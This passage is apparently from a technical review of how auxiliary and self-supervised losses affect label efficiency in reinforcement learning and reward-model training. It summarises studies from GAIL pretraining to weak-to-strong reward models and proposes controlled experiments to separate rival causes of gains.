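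Chen and colleagues also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The agent is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's, so the discriminator works much like a reward model. Here they used the five objectives only for pretraining. The results table marks eight of 70 differences as significant gains, but three or four would be expected by chance if pretraining had no effect. Four of the eight come from one game, CoinRun, where the two objectives that involve actions raised the score on new levels from 3.4 to about 6. On cheetah-run, all five objectives lowered the score, from 449 to between 265 and 380.

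The CoinRun gain is weak evidence about reward learning because pretraining initialised both the discriminator and the policy, and either could have caused it. Chen and colleagues add that a GAIL discriminator does not generally converge to a valid reward function.

They also give a reason why reward models might benefit more than policies do. The right action often depends on a small detail, such as a heading that differs by a few degrees, whereas the reward often depends on something obvious, such as whether the robot is inside a coloured region. In CoinRun, the representations from an image-reconstruction encoder clustered by expected return but not by action. But pretraining GAIL with the same objective gave no clear gain in CoinRun (3.0 on new levels, versus 3.4 without it), so the explanation is still a conjecture.

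### Image augmentation without an auxiliary loss

Reinforcement learning from images gives a similar result. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) added self-supervised losses to a standard agent on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The losses included contrastive learning, reconstruction, recognising rotated images, and predicting actions, rewards or next states. Each agent had 100,000 steps of experience, and each result combines ten random seeds.

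Of the 19 approaches with a self-supervised loss, 11 failed to improve on the same agent with random cropping alone. Some did worse than an agent with no augmentation. None beat DrQ, which has no auxiliary loss and averages value estimates over two randomly altered copies of each image.

The type of augmentation mattered as much as the choice of loss. Performance on cheetah-run rose and then fell as the cropping became stronger. If a researcher trains an agent with both a contrastive loss and well-chosen crops, and compares it with an agent that has poorly chosen crops or none, they could credit the loss with a gain that comes from the crops.

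The pattern changed in other settings. On seven Atari games, augmentation made the agent worse overall, and only a reconstruction loss clearly improved it. When a real robot arm had to reach a target, agents learned nothing useful without augmentation, and simple cropping beat both DrQ and the auxiliary losses. Li and colleagues conclude that no loss or augmentation works best everywhere.

There is reason to expect a different balance in reward learning. Li and colleagues' agents received the true reward at every one of 100,000 steps, whereas a reward model may have only 50 comparisons, so far more of what it learns depends on its inductive bias. REED's image-augmentation control is consistent with this, as augmentation helped the walker little with 50 labels and much more with 1,000.

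### No consistent order among tasks

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) found that the best auxiliary task depends on the game. They pretrained encoders on recordings of random play in six Atari games, then trained the whole agent on the game's reward. They used pretraining for their main comparison because joint training would have mixed the effect of each task with the effects of its weight and learning-rate schedule.

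They also had evidence that the representation was the bottleneck. When they erased a trained agent's output layers and kept the rest, the agent relearned its policy far faster than it had first learned it.

The figures below are final scores as a percentage of the score without pretraining. In the dynamics task, the network has to find which frame in a short sequence has been replaced with another.

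| Pretraining task | Qbert | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 101 | 91 | 97 | 96 |
| Dynamics | 105 | 102 | 61 | 37 |
| Inverse dynamics | 97 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Image reconstruction | 82 | 107 | 51 | 62 |
| Reward, dynamics and inverse dynamics | 111 | 105 | 99 | 110 |

In Pong and Seaquest, all of these scores lie between 99 and 102. Learning to predict the reward is not reliably the best way to prepare an agent to earn it. The dynamics task helps in Qbert but greatly hurts performance in Breakout. Each result averages only three runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

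Combining the three tasks was the safest choice. It improved data efficiency, measured by the area under the learning curve, by a factor of 1.3 over all of training and 2.7 over the first sixth. Shelhamer and colleagues say the early advantage arose because a new policy still behaves much like the random one in the recordings. A reward model's encoder could lose its advantage in the same way if nobody retrained it as the policy improved.

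### Searching for the loss automatically

If results depend on which task a researcher happens to pick, a computer could do the picking. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search*, defined a space of about 7.5 × 10²⁰ losses. Each loss takes some of the states, actions and rewards in a short sequence and predicts others. The search works as follows:

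1. It trains an agent with each of 100 candidate losses.
2. It ranks the candidates by how quickly and how well the agents learn to earn reward.
3. It keeps the top quarter and alters or recombines them to make the next 100.

The search used up to 16,000 hours of GPU time on each of three control tasks. The winning loss predicts

(r_t, r_{t+1}, s_{t+2}, s_{t+3}) from (s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}, a_{t+3})

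where s, a and r are states, actions and rewards. It looks unlike anything a person would design, since it includes a reward from before the first state it is given.

The winning loss also worked on tasks that the search had not used. After 100,000 steps on three such control tasks, it scored 872, 815 and 862, while CURL, a well-known contrastive method, scored 767, 582 and 769. On 26 Atari games, its average score was 57% of human performance, compared with 38% for CURL and 36% for DrQ. The benefit of auxiliary losses therefore doesn't depend entirely on hand-picking a loss for each task. However, the main results for the control tasks leave out DrQ, which beat CURL in Li and colleagues' tests.

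Li and colleagues searched more narrowly, over the weights of a fixed list of losses and the strength of the augmentation. The best combination outperformed every individual loss on the control tasks but did worse than DrQ. A similar search on one Atari game produced a combination that did poorly on most of the other games.

The search by He and colleagues can't be applied directly to reward learning because it ranks losses by the true reward, which a reward model is supposed to replace. The winning loss also predicts rewards, which unlabelled recordings lack. A designer could instead search in simulators with known rewards, exclude rewards from the candidate losses, and use the winner on a new task without using any labels there. None of these experiments tests whether that loss would still work on the new task.

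Across the thousands of losses evaluated, results also depended heavily on the setting. On the cheetah task, losses that included reconstructing the current state scored 42 points higher on average than those that didn't when the input was images, but 50 points lower when it was state vectors. Forward dynamics was the most dependable component, with an average effect that was positive on five of the six tasks searched, though clearly positive on only three.

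### Reward models trained on another model's labels

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested auxiliary losses directly on reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They studied weak-to-strong learning, in which a small model labels data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

Le and colleagues used six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the training set with its original labels. The teacher then labeled the other half with probabilities, and an 8-billion-parameter student was trained on those labels alone. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category.

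A student model that beat its teacher on familiar data did not always beat it on unfamiliar data. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 percentage points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL, an unfamiliar dataset. However, among Llama students trained on the helpfulness datasets, the gain over the teacher was larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data in four of six cases.

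Le and colleagues tested two auxiliary objectives. The first, from earlier work, rewards the student for confident predictions so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The second is their own method, ANCHOR, which keeps the student's hidden states h close to those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model:

L = L_pref + λ · mean of (h − h_frozen)²

The mean covers the response tokens and all dimensions of the final layer, and λ is 0.0001. Like GRM's text loss, this term limits how much fine-tuning can distort the pretrained features, but it needs no text head.

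They also tested whether simpler ways of restraining the student would work as well. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate than the teacher a Llama student was after training on HelpSteer3.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels only | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
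| Fewer trainable parameters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Averaging with the pretrained weights | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

On average across the two unfamiliar datasets, stopping early gives almost 40% of ANCHOR's improvement over the plain student, and penalizing weight changes gives about 70%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from restraining the fine-tuning in some way, and a smaller part from restraining the hidden states specifically.

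This setting also favours ANCHOR. It beats the plain student by an average of only 0.9 points across all 24 combinations of model family, training set and unfamiliar test set. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR was 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

Most of the plain students' shortfall on unfamiliar data comes from differences between the datasets, including their prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so better labels would not have solved the problem either. Le and colleagues compared each student with a large model trained on the original labels of the test dataset. The plain students were 6.4 points behind, and large models trained on the original labels of the student's dataset were still 5.2 points behind. The experiments do not vary the number of labels, so they measure robustness rather than label efficiency.

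### Rival causes

Adding an auxiliary loss usually changes other things too, and an experiment on label efficiency has to rule out several of them as causes of any gain. The controls for ANCHOR address some of these changes.

A gain may come from using more unlabelled data. The extra loss trains the encoder on recordings that the baseline never uses. Training on those recordings with any task might help, so the baseline needs to use them in some way too.

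REED's gain may come from taking more gradient steps. In the last round of labelling on the walker, its passes over the recorded steps amount to almost 4 million training examples, while PEBBLE, the baseline, has only a few thousand labelled steps. A fair control would give PEBBLE the same maximum number of updates but let it stop early, since training it for longer could make it overfit.

**A changed architecture.** New heads and separate encoders can help or hurt by themselves, so the baseline should keep them.

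Many contrastive losses need data augmentation, meaning altered copies of each input, and a gain credited to the loss may come from the augmentation alone. The baseline should therefore train on the same alterations, tuned with equal care. In language models, these might be paraphrases.

Le and colleagues chose λ on HelpSteer3, which has 1,771 validation pairs, and then kept it fixed for the other datasets. That is reasonable for the other datasets, but the HelpSteer3 result benefited from labels that a small project would lack. If a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, an estimate of its accuracy from 100 held-out comparisons has a standard error of 4 points, so a designer with 100 spare labels could hardly tell a good λ from a mediocre one.

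**Differences between ensemble members.** Many methods average several networks or use their disagreement to choose queries. Maulana and Lee (2021), in *Ensemble and Auxiliary Tasks for Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the expected error of an average of M networks into

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance + noise

where the covariance measures how far the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose three networks each have a variance of 1.0 and a covariance of 0.4. Their average has a variance of 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.60. If an auxiliary loss lowers each network's variance to 0.8 but raises the covariance to 0.7, the average has a variance of 0.27 + 0.47 = 0.73. Every network has improved, but the ensemble is worse.

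In Atari experiments, Maulana and Lee found that weak auxiliary tasks helped substantially when divided among the networks in an ensemble, but that giving every task to every network could hurt performance. Their agents learned values from known rewards, but the formula applies to any averaged predictions. A test on a single reward model could therefore give a different result from a test on an ensemble.

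### An experiment that would separate them

For a method that predicts the next state, four versions of the reward model would separate most of these causes.

| Version | Training on unlabelled steps | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | architecture, augmentation and tuning |
| Matching | match altered copies of the same state | the benefit of any self-supervised task |
| Shuffled | predict a next state taken from another step | data, updates and architecture, without real dynamics |
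| Full | predict the true next state | |

The baseline, full, matching and shuffled versions would all use the same network, augmentation, labelled pairs and limit on updates. The experimenter would fix λ beforehand on other tasks. If the full version beats the baseline but not the matching version, the gain doesn't depend on dynamics. The shuffled version's meaningless targets can damage the encoder, so beating it proves little unless the full version also beats the baseline.

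Testing four versions at five label counts, from 50 to 1,000, with ten seeds each takes 200 runs per task. If the standard deviation of scores across seeds is 0.2, as it often was for REED, the difference between two versions' mean scores has a standard error of 0.09. With ten seeds, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 but could easily miss one of 0.1. A second experiment could then let each version choose its own queries, to measure how much of the reduction in labels needed comes from better-chosen pairs.

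### Other ways to save labels

Even when an auxiliary loss does reduce the number of labels needed, there may be an easier way to reduce it. A designer can also choose more informative pairs, let a model label extra pairs, or start from a stronger pretrained network. For the studies that allow an estimate, the table gives the approximate saving as the number of labels or queries the baseline needs divided by the number the method needs.

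| Method | Test | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state prediction (REED) | walker, 50 labels | 6 to 7 times |
| Pseudo-labels (SURF) | walker, 50 labels | almost 4 times |
| Text loss (GRM) | RewardBench, Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | at least 10 times |
| Larger pretrained model | RewardBench, Mistral 7B instead of Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 10 times |
| Choosing pairs (CLARIFY) | two robot-arm tasks, 500 queries | more than 4 times |
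| Choosing pairs (ActiveUltraFeedback) | language reward models | up to 6 times |

The first two rows are directly comparable because they share a task and a baseline. PEBBLE would need roughly 190 labels to match SURF's score of 0.47 on the walker, based on interpolation between PEBBLE's results at 50 and 250 labels.

The rows for the text loss and the larger model both come from Yang and colleagues' experiments. Mistral, the larger model, scored 68.2 with 40,000 pairs and no extra loss, the same as Gemma with 400,000 pairs. Gemma scored 69.5 with 40,000 pairs and the best version of the text loss. The larger model needs more compute every time it scores a response, whereas the text loss adds compute only during training.

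The text loss also helped Mistral, the stronger pretrained model, which did better with the loss and 40,000 pairs than with 400,000 pairs and no extra loss.

Pseudo-labels work best on familiar data. In Le and colleagues' experiments, students trained only on a teacher's labels were on average 1.0 point less accurate on their own dataset than large models trained on the original labels. But each teacher needed between 3,931 and 57,698 original labels, so labels were far from scarce.

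The 2025 and 2026 studies do not compare auxiliary losses, query selection and pseudo-labels using the same number of labels. Combining these methods probably doesn't multiply their label savings. PEBBLE selects pairs for labeling on which its reward networks disagree, so an auxiliary loss that makes the networks agree leaves fewer such pairs. If they agree because they all rely on the same wrong feature, PEBBLE will stop selecting the pairs whose labels would reveal the mistake.
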